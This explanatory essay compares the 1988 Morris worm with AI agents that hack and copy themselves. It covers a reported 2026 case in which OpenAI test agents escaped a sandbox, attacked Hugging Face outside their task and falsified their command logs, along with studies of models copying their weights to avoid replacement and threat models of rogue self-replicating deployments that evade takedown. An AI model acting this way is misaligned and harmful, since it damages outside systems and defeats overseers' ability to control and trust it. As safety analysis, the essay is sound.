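Nextgov's *Hugging Face AI breach is 'most consequential hack' since Morris Worm* (2026) quotes Rob Joyce at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas on 5 August. If Joyce meant direct harm, the claim is hard to defend. The attack disrupted one company and reached a few accounts elsewhere, whereas the Blaster worm alone infected at least 100,000 computers in 2003. The claim makes more sense if he meant that the attack was consequential because it showed that AI agents can find unknown flaws and work through a company's network with nobody directing them.

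*When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, from the SANS Internet Storm Center, a service that tracks security threats, cautioned readers against overstating the attack. OpenAI had deliberately turned the safeguards off, so the test measured the models' maximum capability, not how they behave for customers. The techniques were familiar, and on tests like ExploitGym the strongest models solved only 10 to 20 per cent of the tasks. The article also warned that companies benefit from announcing that their products are dangerously powerful, and advised treating OpenAI's account as marketing until someone corroborated it.

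Wijk and colleagues have since read about 1,300 of the agents' records and confirmed the main events. Their check was limited because OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report, and because they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse the records. But Hugging Face had described the same intrusion before it knew who was behind it, so there is little doubt that the attack took place.

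The point about safeguards has held up better. OpenAI later found that running its models with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure during the test more than a hundredfold. But switching off refusals explains only why the agents were willing to hack, not why they attacked a company unrelated to their task after writing that this was out of bounds.

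Other people can also switch safeguards off. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, told Axios that removing them from an open-weight model was "trivial". Experts who spoke to Axios in July expected such models to match the attack within months. In a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence, one of the three investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" and possibly the last one.

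### Could OpenAI be guilty when nobody chose the target?

Bruce Schneier asked how the incident differed from the Morris worm. The main legal difference is intent. Morris wrote his program to enter strangers' computers, and under the 1991 ruling that intent was enough to convict him. OpenAI told its agents to attack particular programs inside a sandbox and tried to keep them there.

*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), an alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, suggests that prosecutors could still use the part of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act that covers reckless damage. They could argue that OpenAI disregarded a known risk when it disabled the safeguards on a highly capable model, told it to exploit software flaws and left it a link to the outside world.

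But recklessness in that provision applies only to the damage. Both that offence and the lesser one for accidental damage require intentional access, so however careless OpenAI was, a prosecutor would still have to find somebody who intended to access Hugging Face's systems.

Criminal intent could be attributed to the agents themselves. Above the Law's *OpenAI’s New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* cites a paper by the legal scholars Daniel Gervais and John Nay, who argue that the law should judge intent by how a system functions, not by whether it has a mind. By that standard, the agents plainly meant to get in. But a court cannot punish an agent, and attributing its intent to OpenAI would mean ignoring the company's efforts to contain it. Above the Law compares the test to a crash test, in which taking the brakes off is not in itself a crime, and concludes that OpenAI has a very good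 case against criminal liability.

Another route is wilful blindness, the doctrine that people who deliberately avoid learning a fact can be treated as knowing it. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), a law firm's advisory, distinguishes three situations. If a user tells an agent to hack someone, the user is guilty in the ordinary way. If the instructions are vague, guilt depends largely on whether a break-in was foreseeable. If the agent does something nobody could reasonably have expected, criminal intent is very hard to prove, unless the operator ignored warnings, disabled safety controls or failed to respond to repeated signs of trouble.

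Alston & Bird published this four weeks before OpenAI's technical report, which contained the kind of evidence the firm describes. The most awkward example for OpenAI is from 26 May, when agents in an unrelated training run found Hugging Face users' credentials online and used them to create a repository on the site. That incident would make it hard for OpenAI to call the July attack unimaginable.

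Even so, this looks more like carelessness than wilful blindness. Some employees saw the agents' activity in May, but by OpenAI's account the people who restarted the tests in July did not learn how important it was. Those people had also just repaired the flaw they knew about. To show wilful blindness, a prosecutor would need evidence that somebody suspected the agents would attack outsiders and chose not to find out. Nothing published so far contains such evidence, though emails might.

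Earlier cases give prosecutors limited help because they involved companies that meant to reach the systems in question, whereas OpenAI had not sent its agents to Hugging Face. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a federal court in Georgia let a claim go ahead over a software update that Porsche had chosen to send remotely to cars and that had caused unintended damage. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a court found that Amazon was likely to succeed on some of its claims against Perplexity, which had designed its AI browser to visit Amazon. The browser shopped in customers' accounts after Amazon had forbidden it. The order against Perplexity is on hold pending an appeal.

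President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Alston & Bird note that it created no new offence, so the gap over intent remains.

### Negligence, and Anthropic's three cases

A civil claim for negligence would not require proof of intent. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care and that this caused a foreseeable loss. Its main evidence would be the warnings in the table above and the fact that OpenAI had a reasoning monitor but had not switched it on for the test. OpenAI could reply that its sandbox failed because of a flaw that even the package store's maker had not known about. But its agents had already found one unknown flaw in the same software two weeks earlier, which weakens that defence.

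A recent California law generally prevents a company that developed or used an AI system from escaping civil liability solely because the system acted autonomously, so OpenAI could not rely on that defence there. The kind of harm might be a greater obstacle to a claim by Hugging Face, which had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and hire investigators. American courts often restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses.

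The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also lets victims sue, and Cohen and colleagues at Ballard Spahr think recklessness or foreseeability might support such a claim. But only people harmed by a violation of the Act can sue, so they would still have to show that the access was intentional, though to a lower standard of proof than in a criminal case.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review the records of its own hacking tests, and within two weeks Anthropic announced that its Claude models had entered the live systems of three outside organisations. According to Cohen and colleagues at Ballard Spahr, Anthropic blamed a configuration mistake that had left some test environments connected to the internet, although it had told the models they had no internet access.

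The models therefore had some reason to think that everything they could reach was part of the exercise, while OpenAI's agents had to get past a barrier and often wrote that they were out of bounds. But leaving a test connected to the internet is more clearly negligent than failing to foresee an unknown flaw.

Two of the three organisations had not noticed the intruder. If that is typical, victims will report only a minority of such accidents, and developers will have to search their own records to find the rest.

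The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus, in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, argues that companies might slow down only if they are clearly held liable for the harm they cause. Liability without proof of fault would end arguments about intent and give developers a strong reason to contain their tests, but it would also discourage them from looking for past incidents or reporting them. Wijk and colleagues felt a milder form of this pressure. They acknowledge that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their decisions about what to publish. A law could reduce the problem by requiring disclosure and punishing concealment more severely than the accident itself.

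### The official response

The investigations announced in August did not rest on the anti-hacking law. On 21 August the Alabama Attorney General's Office announced that it had subpoenaed OpenAI, accusing it of a "complete lack of oversight". MLex, a legal news service, reports that the attorney general, Steve Marshall, was looking for violations of the state's consumer protection laws. Earlier that month Alabama and other states had written to OpenAI demanding that it stop such tests until it could run them safely.

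Consumer protection law is an indirect way to deal with a hacking incident, but it lets a state examine a company's safety controls without proving that anyone intended a crime. In Congress, Senator Josh Hawley began a separate inquiry and gave OpenAI until 1 October to produce internal messages and technical records, CyberScoop reported. Those messages could show what OpenAI's managers knew before they restarted the tests, which matters most in deciding whether they were wilfully blind.

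### Another CERT?

The Foundation for American Innovation puts less weight on blame. It describes the attack as a "normal accident", a term that the sociologist Charles Perrow coined in 1984 for failures that even flawless management of a complex system could not prevent. Since such accidents will happen, it argues, it is fortunate when one does little damage and has an identifiable cause. It thinks the right response is to build institutions like CERT, and that there is less time to do so than there was after 1988. It warns that banning whole categories of experiment would hold back progress without making anyone safer.

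"Normal accident" is too generous a description of what happened, because OpenAI's management had two months of warnings and a monitoring tool that it did not use. Perrow also drew a different lesson from his theory than the Foundation does, as the Foundation acknowledges. He suggested that society might redesign or abandon technologies that produce such accidents. The states' demand for a halt until the tests were safe is closer to his view than the Foundation's position.

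The case for a response organisation holds whether or not the attack is called an accident. For a week after the break-in, Hugging Face had evidence of an attack by an unknown AI and OpenAI had records of a test that had gone wrong, but nobody had compared the two. Hugging Face's evidence even included the network name of OpenAI's package store. The companies made the connection on 20 July, almost by chance. A central body that collected reports from both companies might have made it sooner, if OpenAI had noticed something to report.

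Some people at OpenAI had seen the agents' activity in May, but different people handled the crash in July. A similar failure occurred in 1988, when Edward Wang's message about the finger attack went unread. An outside body could not have fixed the failure within OpenAI, which has since set rules on who must respond to an alert and who can stop a test. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

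When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safety filters rejected the material because it was full of real attack commands, a problem no response team faced in 1988. The company instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own machines, and it advises other organisations to have such a model ready before they need one. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders wider access to its models. A response centre for AI incidents could arrange such access in advance.

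## What does the worm correctly suggest about AI systems?

Writers on AI cited the Morris worm well before the attack on Hugging Face. They have mostly used it, or worms in general, to argue that a program can do great harm without malice, that nobody can simply unplug code that spreads, and that a poorly specified aim is enough to cause trouble.

### How writers have used the worm

The easiest of these claims to defend is that software can cause harm without malice, since Morris probably intended no damage and the worm could not intend anything. Azhar makes this point in the title of a 2026 essay, *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok*. The security specialist Ryan Hurst made a similar argument in *Recurrent Challenges in Autonomous Systems* (2025), which uses the worm and several later failures to show that "even simple autonomous code can cause widespread disruption".

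People usually make the argument about unplugging in reply to the claim that we could always turn a dangerous AI off. In their paper on self-copying models, Air and colleagues write that once an agent starts copying itself outside the system that launched it, "there is no single off switch".

Hurst also makes the argument about aims. He groups the worm with Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges and then spread beyond them, as a case of "imprecise or underconstrained objectives". He imagines the worm as an AI agent told to "survey the size of the internet while not impacting systems". This agent breaks into one machine after another, trying to keep the load on each low.

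This is the weakest use of the worm. Morris's program followed fixed steps, so it had no objective to interpret. Morris did give it a constraint, a limit on copies, but the limit did not work. Even Hurst's invented instruction includes the constraint that matters, and it assumes Morris wanted to measure the internet, which is uncertain.

In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio makes the same argument about aims without mentioning the worm, and it is stronger that way. He imagines people asking an AI to fix climate change. Their instructions are unclear about what counts as harm, so the AI designs a virus that kills much of humanity. It finds a method that its users never considered, which the Morris worm could not do. Hurst gives a real and much milder example from 2024. OpenAI's o1 model was supposed to break into a computer in a hacking exercise, but the target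 had failed to start. The model found a control channel left open and used it to start a new copy of the target that printed the answer.

The worm is most useful for lessons that depend on a program copying itself. A lesson that applies equally to power stations and aircraft may also be true of the worm, but many other accidents would illustrate it just as well.

### A limit that leaks

One new copy in seven skipped Morris's reinfection check, so the check slowed the worm's growth but didn't stop it. An imperfect limit can still stop a program's growth if each copy makes few enough attempts to replicate. Suppose each copy makes c attempts to start another before it dies, and a share p of those attempts get past the limit. Each copy then leaves cp successors on average, and the population grows only if cp is greater than 1. With p = 1/7, a program whose copies made five attempts each would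 die out. The copies of Morris's worm that skipped the check kept trying until somebody killed them or shut down the host.

Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White found a threshold of this kind when they modelled computer viruses as an epidemic. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026), a study of weaknesses in AI trading systems, cites their result that an infection persists only above a level set by the rates of contact and cure.

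The AI counterpart is a filter, or a trained tendency to refuse, that stops most harmful attempts but not all. In the later test of the Morris II email worm, about one generated message in five infected another assistant. If a filter caught 95 per cent of those infectious messages, one message in 100 would still infect another assistant. An assistant that sent 50 messages before anyone cleaned it would then infect 0.5 others on average, and the outbreak would fade. One that sent 300 would infect three, and the outbreak would grow even though the filter had performed very well in testing.

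A worm can also get past a defence by trying repeatedly. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, roughly estimates in *Import AI 467* (Clark, 2026) that the Toronto group's AI-driven worm completes a full attack about 37 per cent of the time. He multiplies its success rates at finding a weakness (about 80 per cent), exploiting it (53 per cent) and copying itself (88 per cent). If every further attempt on a host had the same independent chance, the worm would succeed within three attempts 75 per cent of the time and within five attempts 90 per cent of the time. Those figures are too high for real networks, where some hosts would resist every attempt, but they show why a defence that stops most attempts may not contain a worm that keeps trying.

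But a leaky defence can be good enough. In experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, a short warning in the agents' instructions almost completely stopped harmful ideas from spreading. The lesson from 1988 is therefore that designers need to know which side of the threshold they are on, and Morris was far from the safe side.

This similarity is close because both cases follow the same arithmetic. That arithmetic applies to anything that reproduces, including diseases, but not to technology in general, so the similarity is a good reason to cite the worm. It does not apply to the Hugging Face attack, where OpenAI set the number of agents.

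### One copy and many

The worm did its damage when thousands of copies kept reinfecting one another's hosts, which no trial on a few machines would have reproduced. In a 2019 mailing-list argument among people who knew Unix well, one critic thought that Morris would have seen his mistake if he had tried the worm on a private network. Doug McIlroy, who had worked on early Unix at Bell Labs, replied that "Morris wouldn't have seen the trouble in a small network test". He reasoned that a machine could face only about as many attacks at one time as there were machines in the network, so a small network would never produce a heavy load. Warner (2019), answering McIlroy, recalled that the check for existing copies had bugs of a sort that a small test would probably have missed.

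McIlroy judged the worm too favorably because he assumed that a host rarely ran more than one copy. A small test of the worm's check for other copies would also have revealed faults. Eichin and Rochlis reproduced them with a program that only ran the check and listened for other copies. Morris could have discovered on a single machine that his limit on copies sometimes failed, but he would have needed a large network to see how much that mattered.

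The anthropologist Christopher Kelty doubts that the worm created any special danger at the level of the network. In *The Morris Worm* (2010), he argues that security researchers see a worm's risk as the risk to one computer multiplied by the number of computers it affects. That calculation works for guessed passwords but not for the overload, because the load on each host depended on how many of its neighbours had the worm. The University of Utah's main computer, for example, became overloaded much faster once the worm had also reached the machines around it.

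The corresponding worry for AI is that a developer tests one agent and then many run at once. The July 2026 attack is the best evidence of this. OpenAI had set each agent to work alone, and an isolated agent with an impossible task might have got stuck. Instead, the agents shared what they found on a message board, and at least one continued with an attack it considered outside its task because its peers were doing so. The AI case is more troubling than the 1988 one in this respect, because the agents changed one another's decisions, whereas copies of the worm mostly competed for processor time.

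Agents can also affect one another without exchanging messages. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* describes agents that share an environment, such as a market where each reads prices set by the others' trades. Suppose a thousand agents run on the same model, and each sells when a share falls by 2 per cent. A test of one agent would show a small, sensible sale, but with all of them in the market, the first sales could push the price down far enough to trigger the rest. There would be no infected agent to isolate. The paper lists a circuit breaker, a rule that halts trading, as the remedy.

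McIlroy's point applies to the AI experiments too. A team of six agents or a network of 33 machines can show whether something spreads, but not what a very large population would do.

The likeness is real and well supported, but it is not specific to worms. Power grids and markets also behave differently from their parts. Hurst also cites the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost about $440 million in a day in 2012 because of faulty software that did not copy itself. Charles Perrow developed the idea of the "normal accident", which the Foundation for American Innovation applies to OpenAI, after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

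### The same flaw everywhere

Many hosts ran Berkeley's version of Unix, so one mistake in its mail program opened hundreds of unrelated sites to the worm. Sites with other types of machine escaped. Kelty's multiplication is right here, because a flaw becomes more dangerous in proportion to the number of computers that have it.

Widely used software still matters for conventional worms, including ones that people might write with AI's help. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, Halstead and Righetti (2026) say the main obstacle is a shortage of what they call "elite exploits", attacks that work on widely used software, need no action by the user and give the attacker extensive control. In April 2017 somebody leaked exploits of this kind developed by the National Security Agency, and within three months two destructive worms, WannaCry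 and NotPetya, had used them. Halstead and Righetti estimate the damage at about $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya.

They also asked security experts and experienced forecasters to suppose that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop such an exploit in three months. Under that assumption, the median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Only 17 to 21 people answered each round, so the result is a rough guide at best. The median expert did not expect AI to reach that level until 2031. Halstead and Righetti now consider that forecast too cautious after the rapid progress of 2026.

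An AI-driven worm depends less on a shared flaw than the Morris worm did, because it designs an attack for each device. Nicolas Papernot, who led the Toronto project, says in eNCA's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* (2026) that defenders therefore have to anticipate every weakness, including reused passwords and badly configured databases. Variety among machines protected Ohio State University in 1988, but the Toronto worm spread through a network with many versions of Linux and Windows.

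AI models themselves may be the closer parallel to Berkeley Unix, because a few of them now serve a great many users. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that the belief that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running some models but not others. If a company ran all its agents on one susceptible model, they would all have the same weakness. The attackers in *Share-Borne AI Virus* had to tune their text for each model, which also suggests that a mixture of models would give some protection.

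In one way this weakness is worse than the flaw in the sendmail mail program. Administrators could disable sendmail's debugging mode without affecting ordinary users. Text that spreads between agents exploits their readiness to follow instructions, which *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* calls "the very feature that makes agents useful", and no patch can remove that. However, repairs could reach users much faster than in 1988. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change it for every customer at once, whereas thousands of administrators had to repair sendmail one machine at a time. Nobody can change every copy of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

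The software around the models is another shared component. A flaw in OpenClaw, a free program for running AI agents, could expose agents whichever model they used. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay from early 2026, reports that OpenClaw had become the most popular project on the code-sharing site GitHub and that other programmers had made 51,000 copies of its code. The code contained 4.7 million words, and the essay expresses strong doubt that any human knows all of it. Spafford gives a similar description of the mail program sendmail. Administrators who would happily rewrite parts of the operating system were unwilling to change sendmail, and most knew little about how it worked.

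The similarity is therefore strong, for both the models and the software that runs them. But the danger of relying on one common component is familiar from many other fields, such as farming, where a single disease can destroy a uniform crop. The only further lesson from the worm is that a self-copying program can find the flaw everywhere within hours.

### No way to call it back

Morris had not built in a command to stop the worm. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, he briefly considered releasing a second worm to neutralise the first, then realised the situation was beyond his control. The trouble Welchia caused in 2003 suggests he was wise not to try.

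Whether anyone could recall an AI system depends on what it copies and what it needs to run. *Personality self-replicators* describes agents whose identity consists of about 50 kilobytes of text. Such an agent can send this text to a new server in about a second and start a copy there, while the underlying model stays with its provider. Each copy therefore depends on outsiders who could stop it. The hosting company could close the server, the model's provider could refuse its requests, and payment firms could cut off its money. Defenders might also find a security flaw in the software that runs it. *Personality self-replicators* predicts that shutting down such agents will range from simple to very difficult, and will be hardest when they use open-weight models and servers spread across many owners.

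Guan and colleagues designed the Toronto worm to be one of the hard cases. It needed no outside AI service "that could be monitored or disabled", and Clark quotes their conclusion that it had no single point of control. The main experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the researchers could have stopped the copies from planning attacks by switching off the GPUs they had provided. A separate test, in which the worm installed its own model on captured machines, is better evidence.

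Anthropic warned in October 2026 that small models might soon copy themselves onto household devices. CBS News' *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices* (2026) mentions smart televisions and appliances. Papernot says that many of these devices have very poor security and that people often don't update them, so a copy might run for a long time unnoticed. This is a forecast, and nobody has reported such an outbreak.

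The Morris worm shows that people can stop a spreading program even when it has no single off switch. Thousands of administrators could each deal with their own machines, and most sites were free of the worm in two days. Other malicious programs with no single off switch have lasted longer. *Personality self-replicators* cites Emotet, which was spreading again within a year of police from eight countries seizing its servers in 2021.

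The comparison is strong for an AI system that carries an open-weight model with it, but weak for one that depends on a company's servers. OpenAI could have shut down its agents in July at any time if it had known what they were doing. Copies are hard to recall mainly because they run on machines their author doesn't control, so the worm is worth citing on this point. Papernot points out that a human still launches an AI-driven worm and can decide beforehand whether to include a way to stop it, as the Xerox researchers did.

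### Cutting off help

In 1988 many sites turned off their mail or disconnected from the network to protect themselves, which delayed Andy Sudduth's warning and Berkeley's first repairs.

The nearest AI equivalent would be a defence that takes AI away from the defenders. Clark thinks people may have to release their own agents onto the internet to act like white blood cells against hostile ones. If both sides used the same company's model, suspending it during an attack would stop the defenders' agents as well as the attackers'. This has not happened in any published case. The closest case is Hugging Face's in July, when the safety filters of commercial models rejected its evidence and it had to use an open-weight model. But those filters were in place before the attack, and nobody had cut a connection in a panic. OpenAI did lose something through its own countermeasures, because rebuilding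 its package store in early July erased the agents' first message board before the people in charge had understood it.

This is the weakest of the five similarities because there is so little evidence for it. It is also not specific to worms, since the same thing can happen in any emergency where the rescuers depend on the failing system.

Papernot recommends that developers keep new models off the internet until they understand the models' behaviour. The experience of 1988 does not count against this precaution, because isolating a model before a test cuts nobody off from urgent advice, whereas the sites that disconnected in 1988 did so just as other people were trying to tell them how to remove the worm. Papernot also wants developers to have to report security incidents, because outside researchers currently learn only what the companies choose to release and cannot prepare defences against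 attacks they have not heard about.

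## Where does the comparison with AI fail?

Two publications took opposite views of self-copying AI within a month of each other in autumn 2024. In *AI Replication*, the security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) considered it extremely unlikely in the short to medium term. METR, in its rogue replication threat model, treated it as a danger in its own right. Air and colleagues credit METR's work with defining agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the feared result as a self-sustaining population of agents that outlives its original task and runs without authorisation.

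The two sides disagreed less about what such an agent would need. Rohlf listed computing power, storage and memory, and either the money to pay for them or the skill to steal them. He mainly doubted whether any model could get them.

Both pieces are older than every model in Palisade's replication test. METR's more recent view falls between theirs. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR concluded that these agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it highly robust against attempts to find and stop it. METR expected that robustness to increase substantially within months. The companies took part voluntarily and could have withdrawn without anyone announcing it.

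The Morris worm is a poor guide to the purpose, methods of attack, size, visibility and running costs of such a deployment. Some of these differences make the AI case more dangerous than the comparison implies, and others make it less dangerous.

### Copying as a means

Morris programmed his worm to copy itself, so every copy tried to reproduce for as long as it ran. The AI system that safety researchers worry about would have some other goal and would copy itself because doing so helped it achieve that goal. Air and colleagues give the usual argument that an agent with a long task does better the longer it survives, the more resources it controls and the less likely anyone is to switch it off.

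There is now good evidence that AI agents sometimes use forbidden methods to achieve ordinary goals. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that an Australian man's request to book a sold-out fitness class led to the country's first known autonomous AI hack. The podcaster Robert Wiblin blames training that rewards models for solving problems aggressively, by whatever means they can find.

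There is less evidence on copying, and it comes from constructed tests. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server when told that they would be replaced. In one trial from *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, an agent had to keep a service running under a threat of termination. It set up a complete second service as a backup instead of just enlarging the existing one.

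A goal should in principle limit the copying. One backup is very useful to an agent that needs to survive, but a hundredth adds almost nothing and uses up resources. The worm had no such reason to stop. But this limit works only if the agent can tell when it has enough copies. In another trial from the same study, an agent misjudged whether it had finished its task and kept creating deployments that nobody needed. This is closer to Morris's mistake than most of the AI examples that people compare with the worm.

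The difference in purpose disappears when a person deliberately launches an AI-driven worm, because that person tells it to spread. It might also fade over time in a population that started by accident. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that replication could favour systems suited to survival and spread. If copies vary, for example because each one edits its own instructions, those that copy themselves most will eventually outnumber the others, whatever the original was for. That would take many generations, and the longest line of descent in the Toronto experiment was seven generations.

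An accidental outbreak of self-copying AI seems less likely than one would expect from the worm, because the agent must first have a reason to copy itself. It could be more dangerous once started, because the same reason would lead the agent to resist removal. Within two days, programmers at MIT and Berkeley had worked out everything the worm could do by decompiling it, but nobody can read an AI agent's goals from its weights in the same way.

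### New ways in

The worm had three fixed ways to break into a host, whereas an AI-driven worm can devise a new attack for each host. Even fixed attacks have done great damage because people patched too late. Guan and colleagues point out that a patch for the flaw behind WannaCry and NotPetya had been available for months before either worm struck.

Rohlf wrote in 2024 that no existing model could find and exploit flaws well enough to spread this way. He thought remote systems would be especially hard to exploit because an attacker cannot study them closely. He was more concerned about an agent escaping its sandbox, since it would have direct access to the software that confined it. In the July 2026 attack, OpenAI's agents bore out that concern by escaping their sandbox, but they also overturned his broader objection by then working their way through Hugging Face's network from outside.

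His explanation of why large worm outbreaks became less common after the 2000s has held up better. Software flaws became too valuable to waste on a conspicuous worm, so spies and criminals used them secretly. Operating systems began to place programs at unpredictable memory addresses, which made attacks like the Morris worm's buffer overflow harder. Defenders also patched faster and coordinated better. These changes would still hinder an AI-driven worm, although it would have more ways around them.

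Copies of an AI system can also learn from earlier copies. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which small models left notes for later copies of themselves. The rate at which they succeeded in setting up a working model rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones. Copies of the Morris worm did not pass on even a list of the hosts they had already infected.

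Adapting to each target takes time, however, because a model has to examine the target, write an attack and often try again. The Toronto worm took a week to reach about 20 hosts, whereas the Morris worm made Utah's main computer unusable in 77 minutes. Guan and colleagues report that models small enough to run on one GPU tend to forget passwords they have found and repeat attacks that have already failed. The researchers compensated with software that broke the work into stages and supplied technical details when the model needed them, so some of the worm's apparent ingenuity came from people.

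Defenders can use the same abilities. Rohlf expected that if a model could find flaws, people would use it to fix them, and Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their own worm to do this. They also recommend dividing networks into isolated parts. Like renaming the compiler in 1988, this doesn't require knowing in advance what the next attack will be.

Even so, adaptation is the clearest way in which runaway AI is more dangerous than the worm suggests. A well-run company may be able to use AI to find the weaknesses in its own systems first, but most households have nobody to do this for their televisions and routers.

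### Kilobytes and gigabytes

The worm was small enough to send almost anywhere. Its three files, two compiled versions of the main program and 99 lines of text, probably came to less than 200 kilobytes. One of Arpanet's 56-kilobit-per-second lines could have carried 200 kilobytes in about half a minute.

GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has about 743 billion parameters, or individual weights. That figure comes from vLLM's *GLM-5.2* (2026), a guide to running the model. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up about 743 gigabytes. Over a link that carries one gigabit, or a billion bits, per second, the transfer time is:

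743 billion bytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 1 billion bits per second ≈ 5,900 seconds

This is just under 100 minutes if nothing else is using the link. A home connection with an upload speed of 20 megabits per second would need almost three and a half days.

The receiving machine must then be able to run the model. According to vLLM, this version of GLM-5.2 needs at least 893 gigabytes of GPU memory, and the standard set-up is a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips. The Morris worm ran on two types of machine that were common in 1988, but very few computers today could run GLM-5.2.

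Smaller models are easier to move. The table below gives the minimum transfer time for several systems over a one-gigabit link, assuming one byte per parameter for Gemma.

| What has to move | Size | Transfer time | Hardware that can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Morris worm's files | Perhaps 200 KB | Under 0.01 seconds | A VAX or Sun-3 of 1988 |
| An agent's instructions only | About 50 KB | Under 0.01 seconds | Almost any server, using a model hosted elsewhere |
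| Gemma 4 (26 billion parameters) | About 26 GB | 3.5 minutes | 15 cheap TV boxes working together |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 119 GB | 16 minutes | Two H100 GPUs |
| GLM-5.2 | 743 GB | 99 minutes | Eight H200 GPUs |

An agent can avoid nearly all of this by copying only its instructions and calling a model hosted elsewhere. It would then be as easy to move as the Morris worm but would depend on the model's provider.

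An agent that uses an open-weight model might not have to send the weights itself. In some of Palisade's runs, most often with Claude Opus 4.6, the agent identified the weights it had to install as publicly available and, unprompted, had the new machine download them from Hugging Face. This takes the load off the first machine's connection, and the download looks like those developers make every day.

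Compression can also reduce a model's size. Rohlf pointed out that an agent short of resources could accept lower precision to keep running, and for GLM-5.2 the loss of quality may be small. *GLM-5.2-W4AFP8*, a compressed version that stores most of the weights in half a byte each, takes up 368 gigabytes instead of 755. (Its developers count slightly more parameters than vLLM does.) They found no measurable loss of quality. At that size the transfer would take about 49 minutes.

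Nolan reports that Anthropic's researchers split a version of Gemma 4, a small open-weight model from Google, across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the model, but together they could run it slowly. Even the compressed GLM-5.2 would fill the entire memory of 92 such boxes.

In a separate test, Anthropic placed an AI-driven worm on one of eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. With GLM-5.2, the worm reached all eight machines in four of five trials and set up a working model on each. Smaller models completed individual steps but not the full sequence. A real TV box could not run GLM-5.2, so the test does not show that a capable model can spread between household devices. Anthropic estimated that a small model could match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

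Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the test was "engineered to succeed". The researchers' software launched the AI programs, which had instructions to spread, and the target machines required no login. These are fair criticisms of the test as a forecast of an outbreak. They matter less to the question of whether TV boxes can run the model, because the ones in the test did.

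For now, a self-copying model is less dangerous than you would expect from the worm, because its large size makes it spread more slowly and to far fewer machines. This protection is weakening as small models improve, and it hardly applies to an agent that copies only its instructions.

### Staying small

Morris wanted his worm to go unnoticed, but it overloaded its hosts and was discovered. The worm had no routine for checking how busy its host was, so it could not correct the problem. An AI agent could check the load average, as an administrator would, and stop copying when it rose. An agent with a reason to persist would have a reason to do this, since overloading its hosts could expose it too.

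An AI model that spreads slowly can still infect many devices. Anthropic expects the number of devices infected by a small self-copying model to double every few days, according to Nolan. If it doubled every three days, one infected device would become about 1,000 in a month and a million in two. The company said in ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) that such a system "would be challenging to shut down". But a TV box that uses most of its memory for part of an AI model may become too slow to use, so even a slow outbreak might lead owners to complain.

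Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, express the condition for survival as a race between new copies and removals:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

Here λ_spawn is the rate at which new copies appear and λ_takedown is the rate at which defenders remove them. If both rates are steady, the population grows when copying alone would double it in less time than defenders need to remove half of it. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for organisations to detect an intrusion. A population that could double every three days would keep growing if defenders took 10 days to remove half the copies. The comparison is rough because the 10-day figure covers intrusions of all kinds and measures the time to detection rather than removal.

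A self-copying model leaves traces. Air and colleagues list large file transfers, unusual GPU use, new programs serving a model and network scans. But AI companies produce the first three themselves all the time. Palisade's agents also used several file transfer methods and configured each copy differently, so a defender could not look for one fixed pattern. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, which leaves little time for a person to investigate before the next copy starts.

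Real agents have not been especially discreet so far. OpenAI's agents crashed the company's package store with their traffic a week before they attacked Hugging Face, although some falsified the records of their own commands. The Toronto worm had no features for hiding, so the published experiments provide little evidence of how well an AI population could stay hidden if it tried.

Staying small also has drawbacks for the AI, because a handful of copies can do less than thousands and is easier for defenders to wipe out. To make the population more robust, the AI has to add copies, which creates more traces. METR's finding that agents could start small rogue deployments but not highly robust ones fits this trade-off.

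Runaway AI replication is more dangerous than the worm suggests because it could be harder to notice. The worm's malfunction alerted people within hours in 1988, but replicating AI agents might not reveal themselves this way. Normal computer performance is therefore little evidence that no hidden agents are running.

### Who pays for the computing?

The worm used its victims' processors and electricity, so Morris paid for neither. A single copy used so little of both that it would hardly have mattered. A capable AI model needs expensive hardware for as long as it runs, and somebody has to own or rent that hardware.

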